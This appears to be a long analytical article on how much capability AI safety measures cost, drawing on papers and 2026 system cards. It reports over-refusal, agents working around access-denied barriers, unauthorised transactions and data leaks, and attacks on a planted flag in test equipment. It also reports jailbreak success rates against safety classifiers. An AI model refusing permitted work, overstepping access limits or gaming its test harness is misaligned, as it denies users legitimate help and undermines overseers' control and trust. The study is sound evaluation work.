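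The main weakness is that the safety data contained only harmful questions, with no mathematics or ordinary requests mixed in to preserve the model's other skills. OpenAI had shown years earlier that continuing the old training helps preserve them. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of how companies make reasoning models. They also quote DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which describes improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning in the same final stage. A company that saw a 31-point loss would almost certainly change its data before release, so the DirectRefusal result mostly shows how much capability a model can lose when safety training is done carelessly.

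### Preference training with very uneven losses

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair, without a separate reward model. Developers can use DPO to teach refusals, but Yuan's 549 training pairs concerned companies' financial filings. The experiment therefore tested the side effects of a common safety method without using safety data.

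Yuan tested Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on three office tasks with 160 questions each, and compared it with the same model just before preference training. Accuracy at extracting a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date fell by 0.55 points, from 97.5%. Accuracy at writing a correctly formatted request to a software tool fell by 3.5 points, from 98.75%. Accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points, from 93.75% to 63.6%. The average loss was about 11 points, most of it from the sorting task.

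Most of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers over shortened ones, which might explain why the model became so bad at a task that requires a single label. It often chose the wrong category and sometimes invented one, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". But the model hardly got worse at extraction, which also requires a terse answer, and three tasks are too few to establish the cause.

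Yuan ran the training eight times with different random seeds, which is unusual in this literature. Performance on the sorting task fell by 17 to 45 points depending on the seed, so a single run could have produced either figure.

The study also shows how a scoring rule can create a false capability cost. Partway through training, the model began writing "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. Extraction accuracy was 62% when scoring required an exact match and 99% when it accepted both forms. Safety training often changes a model's style, so a developer could easily mistake a change in format for a loss of capability and report it as one.

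### Adding and removing pretraining data

Changing the pretraining data has produced smaller capability losses. *Alignment Pretraining* tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of which were trained on extra synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. Before any further training, models trained on them chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for models trained without them.

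The researchers measured capability after all the models had received the same instruction and preference training. The baseline averaged 49% on seven tests, and the model trained on the synthetic documents throughout pretraining averaged 45%. That model matched the baseline on following instructions but scored 11 points lower on both a set of easy science questions and a test of everyday physical reasoning.

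Two other versions saw the documents only near the end of pretraining and averaged 47%. The paper describes scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as largely consistent, but both versions' scores on it fell from 53% to 47%. A six-point loss on a standard test is hard to dismiss, and a reader who saw only the paper's overall description of a "minimal safety tax" would miss it.

The content of the documents may not have caused these losses. The creators of the original training data had tuned it to improve scores on several of the same tests, so adding almost any other text might have lowered them. Training a model on the same amount of neutral synthetic text would help settle this. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 GPU hours.

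O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed text from the pretraining data so that the model would know little about biological weapons even after someone tampered with it. They compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers on risky biology, and their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that seemed harmless.

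The comparison model had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and was trained on the same amount of text, but unfiltered. On one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the strong filter reduced accuracy from 36% to 24%, about the same as guessing. The average on four general tests fell from 56.05% to 55.53%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

With the weaker filter, the general average rose to 57.88%. Nearly all of that gain came from a seven-point improvement on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a skill with no obvious connection to the virology that the filter removed. Chance differences between training runs could explain the improvement, as could the documents that replaced the discarded ones. Either way, something unrelated to dangerous knowledge changed one score by far more than the half-point drop in the average that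 the experiment found with the strong filter.

The general tests would also miss the filter's effect on the people it is most likely to harm. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that the model kept its harmless biology knowledge. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. But the blocked terms include "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and the name of an HIV drug. In one set of test documents, only 44% of those that the term list flagged were about the target topics. A vaccine researcher might find the filtered model much worse even if its average score on general tests stayed the same.

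The two pretraining studies are not fully independent, because *Alignment Pretraining* built its baseline on the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining run. Both studies therefore overstate the capability cost of their interventions if that run happened to produce an unusually strong model, and understate it if the model was unusually weak.

### Why the results differ so much

How much capability a model loses depends a good deal on the quality of the safety data. Huang and colleagues trained the same model on each of their two datasets, with the same number of examples and the same training settings, and one dataset reduced capability more than four times as much as the other. Researchers have since proposed many ways to reduce the loss in reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including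 better safety examples, shorter reasoning in those examples, and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

How much capability a model loses also depends on the training method. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on alignment data severely lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and that a more constrained form of fine-tuning reduced the loss. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) describes a more elaborate method, which begins with examples of reasoning about safety, selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check. The method is meant to make a model safer with no loss of general ability.

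The order of the training stages probably also matters. In *Safety Tax*, refusal training came last and on its own, so no later training could restore the lost capabilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, all the models were later trained on millions of examples of ordinary conversation, science and mathematics, which may have restored some of what they had lost.

But a late intervention does not have to reduce capabilities much. One version in that study was trained on the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of its pretraining, and it lost about two points on average, compared with four for the version trained on them throughout. Half of the text in that last stage was repeated from earlier training, much as in OpenAI's fix. Continuing to train on earlier data may matter more than when the safety training happens.

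The same intervention can appear to cause no capability loss or a severe one, depending on the tests researchers choose. If Yuan had tested only extraction, the paper would have reported no meaningful loss. O'Brien and colleagues might have found a much larger loss with a virology test, although they would then have had to decide how much of it was intended.

The pretraining studies may have found small capability losses partly because their models had little advanced ability to lose. The baseline in *Alignment Pretraining* solved only 35% of a set of school-level mathematics problems, while s1.1-32B solved 92% of a harder set before its refusal training.

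### From small models to the largest ones

Academic researchers often use small models because they cannot afford large ones. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used a three-billion-parameter model partly because it was cheaper to work with than a seven-billion-parameter one. Commercial models are far larger, and their developers rarely let outsiders repeat the training. So it matters a great deal whether the capability cost measured on a small model predicts the cost on a large one.

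In an older OpenAI experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes of the same model in nearly the same way, which allows a rare comparison across sizes. The table shows how many points each size lost after RLHF without pretraining data mixed in, again with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
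| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French-to-English translation | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

On all four tests, the loss was smaller in the middle-sized model than in the smallest, and greatest in the largest. A researcher who tested only the two smaller models would have predicted that the loss would disappear as models grew. These results come from one family of models from 2022, and some of the pattern may be chance. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a three-point loss on a small model means a three-point loss on a commercial one.

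The fix, however, worked at every size. With it, none of the three models lost more than four points on any of these tests, and all three gained on HellaSwag. Small experiments may therefore be better for finding methods that reduce a capability cost than for predicting its size. Developers can use them to choose a method, but customers and regulators who want to know how much capability a particular product lost to safety training need the actual figure.

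Small models also cannot do much of the work that people buy large ones to do. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that its models cannot reason over long documents or use tools, so researchers cannot use them to test whether an intervention makes a coding agent more likely to fail halfway through a day's work. A loss of one percentage point in reliability at each step could make an agent much more likely to fail a 50-step task, even if the loss were too small to detect on a multiple-choice test.

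Experiments on small models may still be the best practical evidence of how pretraining filters affect capability, because the alternative is to pretrain a second frontier model. A developer could train filtered and unfiltered pairs at several smaller sizes and see whether the gap follows a steady trend. O'Brien and colleagues recommend research on how the effects of filtering change with scale. The developer would still be extrapolating, so it would need to publish the results for each pair to let readers judge whether the trend was steady enough to trust.

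With refusal training, by contrast, a company can measure the loss of capability in the real product by repeating only the later training. That stage probably takes a much larger share of the computing now than it did for InstructGPT, but the company still wouldn't have to pay for pretraining again. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model because they have neither the model from before refusal training nor the company's refusal training data.

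## What AI companies' documents report today

Outsiders mostly rely on a company's own documents to learn how much a safety intervention reduced a model's capabilities. Recent documents contain many of the relevant figures, but companies much more rarely score the same model on legitimate work with and without one intervention, which is the comparison a buyer would most like to see.

The table draws on three releases from 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5, and Moonshot's October launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Maier describes it. Claude Sonnet 5 is below Anthropic's top model tiers.

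| Model | Intervention | Published measure | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removing hacking data | Exploit tasks solved: 90.5% without the removal, 81.0% with it | Intended reduction |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rule about asking for approval | Misaligned outcomes: 3.4% without the rule, 3.0% with it | Safety benefit |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safety training as a whole | Chart of helpfulness on legitimate requests against safe handling of harmful ones | Change since earlier models |
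| GPT-6 Astra | Monitoring of agents | "Significant compute cost" | That there is a cost |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Safety training as a whole | More over-refusal than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in a coding tool | Change since the last model |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | All safeguards | Highest score on each biology test among several versions, including a helpful-only one | Upper limit on dangerous ability |

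Of these, only Moonshot's figure measures a loss of ability against the same model without the intervention, and Moonshot wanted to reduce that ability. The over-refusal results concern legitimate work, but they compare each model with an older one rather than with the same model without its safety training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections for model training, safeguards that act while people use the model, enforcement against accounts after launch, and trusted access. Google could report a capability cost in each section.

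### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI published something close to the full comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. The company gave two versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of many exams written for people, such as the American law-school admission test. The pretrained version averaged 73.7%, and the version trained with RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's ability.

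The pretrained model is a fairer baseline than usual on multiple-choice exams, because the prompt can include worked examples and the model only has to continue the pattern. OpenAI left out free-response questions because its method of collecting written answers probably favoured the version that could follow instructions.

The averages are nearly identical, but scores rose on some exams and fell on others, in some cases by more than ten points. Much of this movement is probably noise, since many of the exams have only a few dozen multiple-choice questions. Still, a reader interested in one subject could not safely rely on the average.

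OpenAI also compared the two versions' calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that gives 80% probability to each of 100 answers gets about 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

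expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. On part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4's error rose from 0.007 before the later training to 0.074 afterwards. This means the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to more than seven.

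RLHF left GPT-4's exam average almost unchanged but made its calibration about ten times worse. That would matter to a law firm that asks a person to check only the answers the model is unsure of, and the firm couldn't have learned it from accuracy scores. OpenAI measured this loss for RLHF as a whole and didn't isolate the part due to refusal training.

The practice continued in a narrower form. In its December 2024 card for the reasoning model o1, OpenAI gave results before and after safety mitigations on its tests of dangerous capabilities, some of which were ordinary software tasks. OpenAI's Astra card mostly compares Astra with the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol 60.5. This comparison shows that the newer model is better at clinical questions, but not whether Astra would have scored, say, three points higher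 without its safety training.

### Scores from different versions of the system

Separate results in one card often come from different configurations, which makes it hard to work out a capability cost from them. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests on harmful requests without system-level safeguards (protections outside the model), but ran the tests for teenage users with their age protections in place. For a prompt-injection test, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, it used a version with safeguards enabled. The tests of deception left out the standard instructions that OpenAI gives the model in its own products.

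Each choice has good reasons behind it. If OpenAI wants to know whether the model itself resists a jailbreak, a classifier that blocks the request first would keep it from finding out. But each configuration has its own set of tasks, so subtracting one score from another would mostly measure the difference between the tests.

Anthropic follows a simpler rule for Sonnet 5, testing the final version with its safeguards on unless it specifies otherwise. The resulting scores are the right ones for somebody deciding whether to buy the model, because they describe roughly what the customer gets. But they also reflect any capability the safeguards took away, and a reader can't tell how much that was without a second score measured with the safeguards off.

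In some cases Anthropic already has that second score. It ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several training snapshots and on a helpful-only version, then reported only the highest score on each test. Suppose the helpful-only version gets 70% on a virology test and the final version gets 62%. The system card would show only the 70%, and readers could not tell which version had produced it.

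Reporting the maximum makes sense for a test of danger, because Anthropic doesn't want to underestimate what an attacker could extract, but it doesn't show the difference between the two versions. Anthropic could publish both versions' scores without further testing, at least for these biology tests, and it has since put two configurations side by side in its cards for the Fable and Mythos models. To measure the collateral loss of capability, Anthropic would also have to run the helpful-only version on ordinary biology.

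On September 22, 19 days after Astra's card appeared, OpenAI also revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. When a company compares a model with and without a safety intervention, a setup error in only one of the two tests would create a false capability cost or hide a real one. Companies that published these costs would need to keep correcting them as they found such errors.

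### Over-refusal and unfinished work

Companies discuss over-refusal more openly than any other side effect of safety interventions. For Astra, OpenAI plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra does better than the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-5.5 on both measures. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats.

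This is good evidence that OpenAI did not achieve its safety gains through more refusals. It doesn't show how much less helpful safety training still makes the model. For example, a model could improve from refusing 6% of some group of harmless requests to refusing 4%, when a version without refusal training might refuse almost none.

The chart also averages over users whom OpenAI treats differently. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more conservatively, and across a wider range of dual-use subjects, for people flagged as potentially high risk. A penetration tester whose ordinary work gets the account flagged could get a much less useful model than the average user. Flagged users are presumably few, so this would barely affect an overall rate. Reporting the over-refusal rate at each setting, along with the share of users on it, would be more informative.

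Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports this in the summary of the model's card, where a busy customer is likely to see it. A security team that reads it could reasonably decide to test Sonnet 5 before switching.

Anthropic also reports a slight increase in what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A refusal count would miss these because the model still answers. For example, when a user asks for help with a business plan, the model might spend three paragraphs on why most businesses fail.

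HealthBench Professional, one of the health tests in OpenAI's card, can show how unwanted text affects a model's score. Long answers tend to score higher on the test, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score is 64.7. If safety training added a 500-character warning to every answer, and the warning earned no points from the graders, the adjusted score would fall by about 1.5 points while the raw score stayed the same.

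Safety interventions can also lead an agent to leave tasks unfinished. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with barriers such as access-denied errors and counted how often they looked for a way around them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI counts the lower rate as an improvement, which it would be for most employers.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for last month's sales figures and the database refuses access. One agent finds a copy in a colleague's shared folder and finishes the report. Another stops and tells the analyst about the error. The first agent is more useful to the analyst that afternoon, but the second is easier for a company to trust with its files. The unfinished report counts as a collateral cost only if the analyst was allowed to use the folder. To measure this fairly, OpenAI would have to include cases with a legitimate alternative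 and count how often the more cautious model gives up anyway.

Training a model not to cheat can falsely appear to reduce its capabilities, and another OpenAI test shows how large the apparent loss could be. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. It planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the model was not supposed to look. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. A scoring program that mistakenly accepted either flag would have credited Sol for every successful attack on the equipment.

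### Safeguards with a published benefit

OpenAI already publishes careful comparisons of the safety benefit of some interventions. The clearest one tests what OpenAI calls a confirmation policy, instructions that tell an agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI ran agents with and without the policy on office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

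| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without | GPT-5.6 Sol with | Astra without | Astra with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

In 1,000 such tasks, the policy would prevent about 108 misaligned outcomes with Sol and about four with Astra. The obvious capability cost is interruption. A person who delegates 50 small purchases but has to approve each one saves much less time than expected. If the policy makes both models stop equally often, the same number of interruptions prevents far fewer misaligned outcomes with Astra, because its training had already removed most of them.

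This means a capability cost measured on one model can't settle whether the same safeguard is worth keeping on the next. The policy may still be a good idea, since it cut Astra's unauthorised transactions by more than a third, and one wrong payment can do more harm than many interruptions. To complete the comparison, OpenAI could add to the table how many tasks each version finished correctly and how many times it stopped to ask. The agents' runs presumably produced both numbers already, since every task had a safe route to completion.

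OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Customers could face higher fees or tighter usage limits as a result, even if no benchmark score changed. "Significant" could mean 3% more computing or 30%, and the difference would matter a lot to a smaller company considering the same safeguard.

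### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing two tasks

Moonshot came closest to publishing a real capability cost. During development, it noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot had not intended to train the model to hack, and the skill developed through broad training in code.

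Moonshot removed the material from both stages before release. The released model solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with the material. The tasks targeted recently disclosed flaws, including some in Node.js, a widely used program for running web services, with the software's usual protections switched on.

Both versions had three attempts at each task, which makes the gap look smaller than it would on a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81% within three attempts would correspond to about 54% and 43% on one attempt. A persistent attacker would then need an average of 2.4 attempts with the released model, compared with 1.8 without the removal and about eight with the older Kimi K3. These conversions are rough because real tasks differ in difficulty, but they suggest that the removal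 would delay such an attacker very little.

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. The effect may have been limited because the removal came late. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and removing material from later stages could not erase that. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered biology text from the start of pretraining, which lowered their model's score on dangerous questions to about the level of guessing.

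Even the 9.5 points are very uncertain. Constantin gives a fourth score on the same test, 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, and all four scores match whole numbers of successes out of 21. If the test had only 21 trials, 9.5 points would be a difference of two successes.

| Model | Published score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
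| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All four scores fit a test with 21 tasks or a multiple of 21, such as 42, but no other total below 150. The match could be a coincidence if Moonshot averaged its results over many runs. Otherwise the test probably has 21 tasks, which would make the entire reduction in hacking ability a difference of two tasks.

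A difference of two tasks out of 21 is very weak evidence. If the two versions of K3.1 Pro got the same result on the other 19 and the removal had no effect, there would still be a one in four chance that both remaining tasks favoured the unfiltered version. If the versions disagreed on other tasks too, the evidence is weaker still. The same percentage difference on 42 tasks would be four tasks, and the chance would be one in 16. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on 21 tasks runs from about −11 to 30 points if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated.

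The reduction is probably real, since it would be surprising if removing security data had no effect on a model's security skills, but its size is almost unknown. The increase from seven tasks with K3 to 17 with K3.1 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

The same uncertainty affects Moonshot's reason for the removal. Maier reports that the company did not want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, while the released version falls behind it. If the test has 21 tasks, each gap is one task.

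K3.1 Pro scored well above K3 on independent security tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). On the firm's version of CyberGym, a security benchmark, K3 scored 58% and K3.1 Pro scored 95%. On its broader Cyber Index, the score rose from 41% to 64%, ahead of a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model at 57%. Moonshot's own test had ranked V4.1-Flash above K3.1 Pro, but the tests differ and the DeepSeek versions may differ too.

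These results don't contradict Moonshot's comparison, because Artificial Analysis used K3 as its baseline and Moonshot used the unfiltered K3.1 Pro. But anyone who saw only one of the two comparisons could be badly misled. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive capabilities. A security officer who read that headline might not expect the model to solve more than twice as many exploit tasks as the one before it.

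Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show whether filtering reduced other capabilities. Maier gives a score for the unfiltered version only on the exploit test. The general coding results published with the release compare K3.1 Pro with K3 or with rival models. On Kimi's internal test of long programming jobs, for example, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%. If filtering had lowered K3.1 Pro's score on that test by two points, the unfiltered version would have scored about 63%, but the published gain would be the same.

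A loss of that kind is plausible because finding an exploitable flaw and repairing one require much of the same knowledge, such as how a program can write past the end of its allotted memory. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, which probably protected most of the skill. Only Moonshot can check this, unless it shares the unfiltered version. Publishing those weights would defeat the purpose of the removal, but the company could give an outside tester temporary access.

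The coding tests would have to be large and tightly controlled. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on technical computer work, Moonshot measured 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, while Franzen reports 67% from Artificial Analysis. The same model's scores differed by more than a point merely because two organisations ran the test, perhaps with different software around the model. Moonshot ran most of its own tests inside Anthropic's Claude Code at maximum reasoning effort. Differences like these could hide a collateral capability loss of one point unless a single tester ran both versions of the model in the same way.

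Despite these weaknesses, Moonshot published a comparison that most companies could make but few have. Maier suggests asking other developers, both open and closed, to report the same thing. This would not provide a figure for every safety intervention, but it is a similar idea. Developers that did so could improve on Moonshot's version with little extra effort by stating the number of tasks and adding a test of ordinary work.

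### Costs in research papers

Some of the most useful figures on capability cost appear in research papers about a specific safeguard. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, which describes classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous subjects, especially chemical weapons.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model used the list to produce large numbers of artificial requests and answers of both kinds, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers then trained one classifier to check what users ask and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier can stop an answer partway through.

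Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers" paper reports both the benefit and the cost of adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Compared with the same unguarded model, refusals on a sample of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing. The paper gives readers almost everything they need, because it ties the cost to one named intervention, uses a sensible baseline and reports the benefit alongside.

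The refusal figure is less certain than the computing figure, because the developer can count the extra computation directly. The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the researchers noted that it was not statistically significant.

Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. The original system checked answers separately from the questions that prompted them, which let attackers split a dangerous exchange into harmless-looking pieces. The new one checks each answer together with the conversation. Running a large classifier on every exchange would take a lot of computing, so a lighter check screens everything first and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system also uses probes, very small detectors that add little computing because they read signals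 the model already produces as it writes.

The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic, or about one conversation in 2,000. It used one-fortieth as much computing as the researchers' baseline, their own single large classifier for whole exchanges. That baseline had a different design from the 2025 system, so dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% by 40 would not give the new system's computing overhead.

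Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can matter to the people it affects. Suppose one conversation in 200 concerns advanced chemistry or biology, and all the refusals occur in those conversations. The classifier would then refuse a tenth of them.

The two papers show a developer reducing a safeguard's cost over about a year, and they give other companies figures to aim for. They are less useful to somebody choosing a product, because after publishing a paper a developer can make the classifier stricter or more lenient and attach it to a different model whose users ask different questions. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, along with exemptions for approved users. A laboratory deciding whether to apply for an exemption needs the refusal rate of the classifier now running on Sonnet 5, measured on questions like its own.

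## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with and without safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and its release documents come close to a test of one model with and without a set of safeguards. Both versions have the same weights, but Fable also has classifiers that, according to Anthropic, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. Any difference between their scores on the same test should therefore come from the classifiers or from chance.

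What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. On the Messages API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, Anthropic by default blocks the request and gives a reason. The developer can retry with another model or opt in to automatic fallback. A biologist whose request is flagged in the app therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer, while one using a small company's research tool may get an error message if the company hasn't set up a fallback.

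Anthropic expected the classifiers to catch harmless requests. In its launch post, it said it had tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos in sessions with no fallback. The classifiers were least selective in biology and chemistry, where most requests went to Opus 4.8.

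Comparing the two versions leaves out the capability lost to refusal training and data filtering, which both versions share. Anthropic also benchmarked Mythos without safeguards, which isn't quite the version that anybody can use. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, get a version with only the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The biology programme that Anthropic planned at launch would instead lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep those for cybersecurity.

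### Four pairs of scores

The June card has scores for both versions on four tests. The table adds Opus 4.8, because its score affects how much a fallback can lower performance.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 | 0.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer through its screen) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0 |
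| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 |

The two SWE-bench differences are too small to mean much. The half-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is two or three problems out of 500. Anthropic averaged five attempts at each problem, and if all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points.

The zero for OSWorld-Verified is less reassuring than it looks. When a classifier hands work to another model, the capability cost is:

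capability cost = share of tasks that fall back × (Mythos's score on those tasks − the score after fallback)

Opus 4.8 trails Mythos by only 1.6 points on this test, so Fable would have lost only that much even if Opus had done every task. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the result about how often the classifiers intervened. In general, even a very imprecise classifier can have little effect on test scores if the fallback model is strong, and the measured loss will grow if the main model improves while the fallback model stays the same.

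Only four of the 26 rows in the June summary table have scores for both versions. Another 15 have scores only for Mythos, and seven only for Fable. Anthropic says it chose which version to test according to context. The Mythos-only rows include research mathematics, long documents and health, while the Fable-only rows are mostly coding and office work.

The two versions probably perform about equally on many of these subjects, but the gap could be substantial on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Without tools, Mythos scored 59.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8. Some of the questions are about biology and chemistry, so Fable's score would presumably fall between the two, but a buyer would have to guess where.

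Mythos's and Fable's scores on a benchmark of legal work are not directly comparable, because the models were tested on different tasks. Mythos scored 16.9 on the public set, while Fable scored 3.6 points lower, 13.3, on a held-out set belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. Opus 4.8 scored about the same on both sets, 9.6 and 10.4, so the held-out tasks are not clearly harder. But without Mythos's score on those tasks, nobody can tell whether the classifiers had any effect.

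Biology is the most serious omission, because that is where Anthropic made the classifiers broadest. On BioMysteryBench, a test of biology research problems, the table gives Mythos's scores but not Fable's. Mythos scored 83.9 on one set of problems and 46.1 on a harder set, while Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 and 40. If the classifiers sent every problem to Opus, Fable would score about 3.5 points lower than Mythos on the first set and about 6 points lower on the second.

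Those losses may be more serious than they sound, because a difference of several points on a benchmark can correspond to a large difference in research. Anthropic reports that in blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. According to the launch post, Mythos also sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and did a week of largely autonomous work in genomics. Anthropic labels these as Mythos results, but readers have to connect them with a later passage on safeguards to realise that Fable would pass most such work to Opus.

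The cybersecurity results mostly show an intended reduction. Anthropic ran Fable on hacking tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests without a fallback, and it made no progress. With fallback, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8. But the same classifiers block some ordinary engineering. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. A company that has lost the source code of an old payroll system might want this. Anthropic published no Fable score on ProgramBench in June because the classifiers block that category of task. Mythos scored 84–93%, depending on the number of attempts, and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%.

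The card gives paired scores, with and without safeguards, for general computer work but not for biology or cybersecurity tests, where the loss should be greatest. The four published differences probably understate how much capability specialists lose because of the classifiers, though they may be about right for a typical software engineer.

### What each fallback cost on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the most informative of the four tests because Anthropic also published how often Fable fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran Mythos five times on each of 89 tasks, for 445 trials. If Fable had the same number of trials, its 3.7-point deficit amounts to about 17 more failures than Mythos had. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, or about 93, a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task.

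In the remaining trials, the same model did the work in both versions. If the classifiers didn't affect those trials, the whole loss falls on the flagged ones:

3.7 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 18 points

A flagged trial was therefore about 18 percentage points less likely to succeed than it would have been with Mythos. If Mythos solves the flagged tasks at its usual rate of 88%, the success rate after a fallback was about 70%.

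That is surprisingly low, because Opus 4.8 working alone solved 82.7% of the whole test. If each fallback simply replaced Mythos's average success rate with Opus's, Fable would have scored:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

Fable's actual score of 84.3 is 2.6 points below this blend. The blend predicts a drop of 1.1 points, but the measured drop is more than three times as large.

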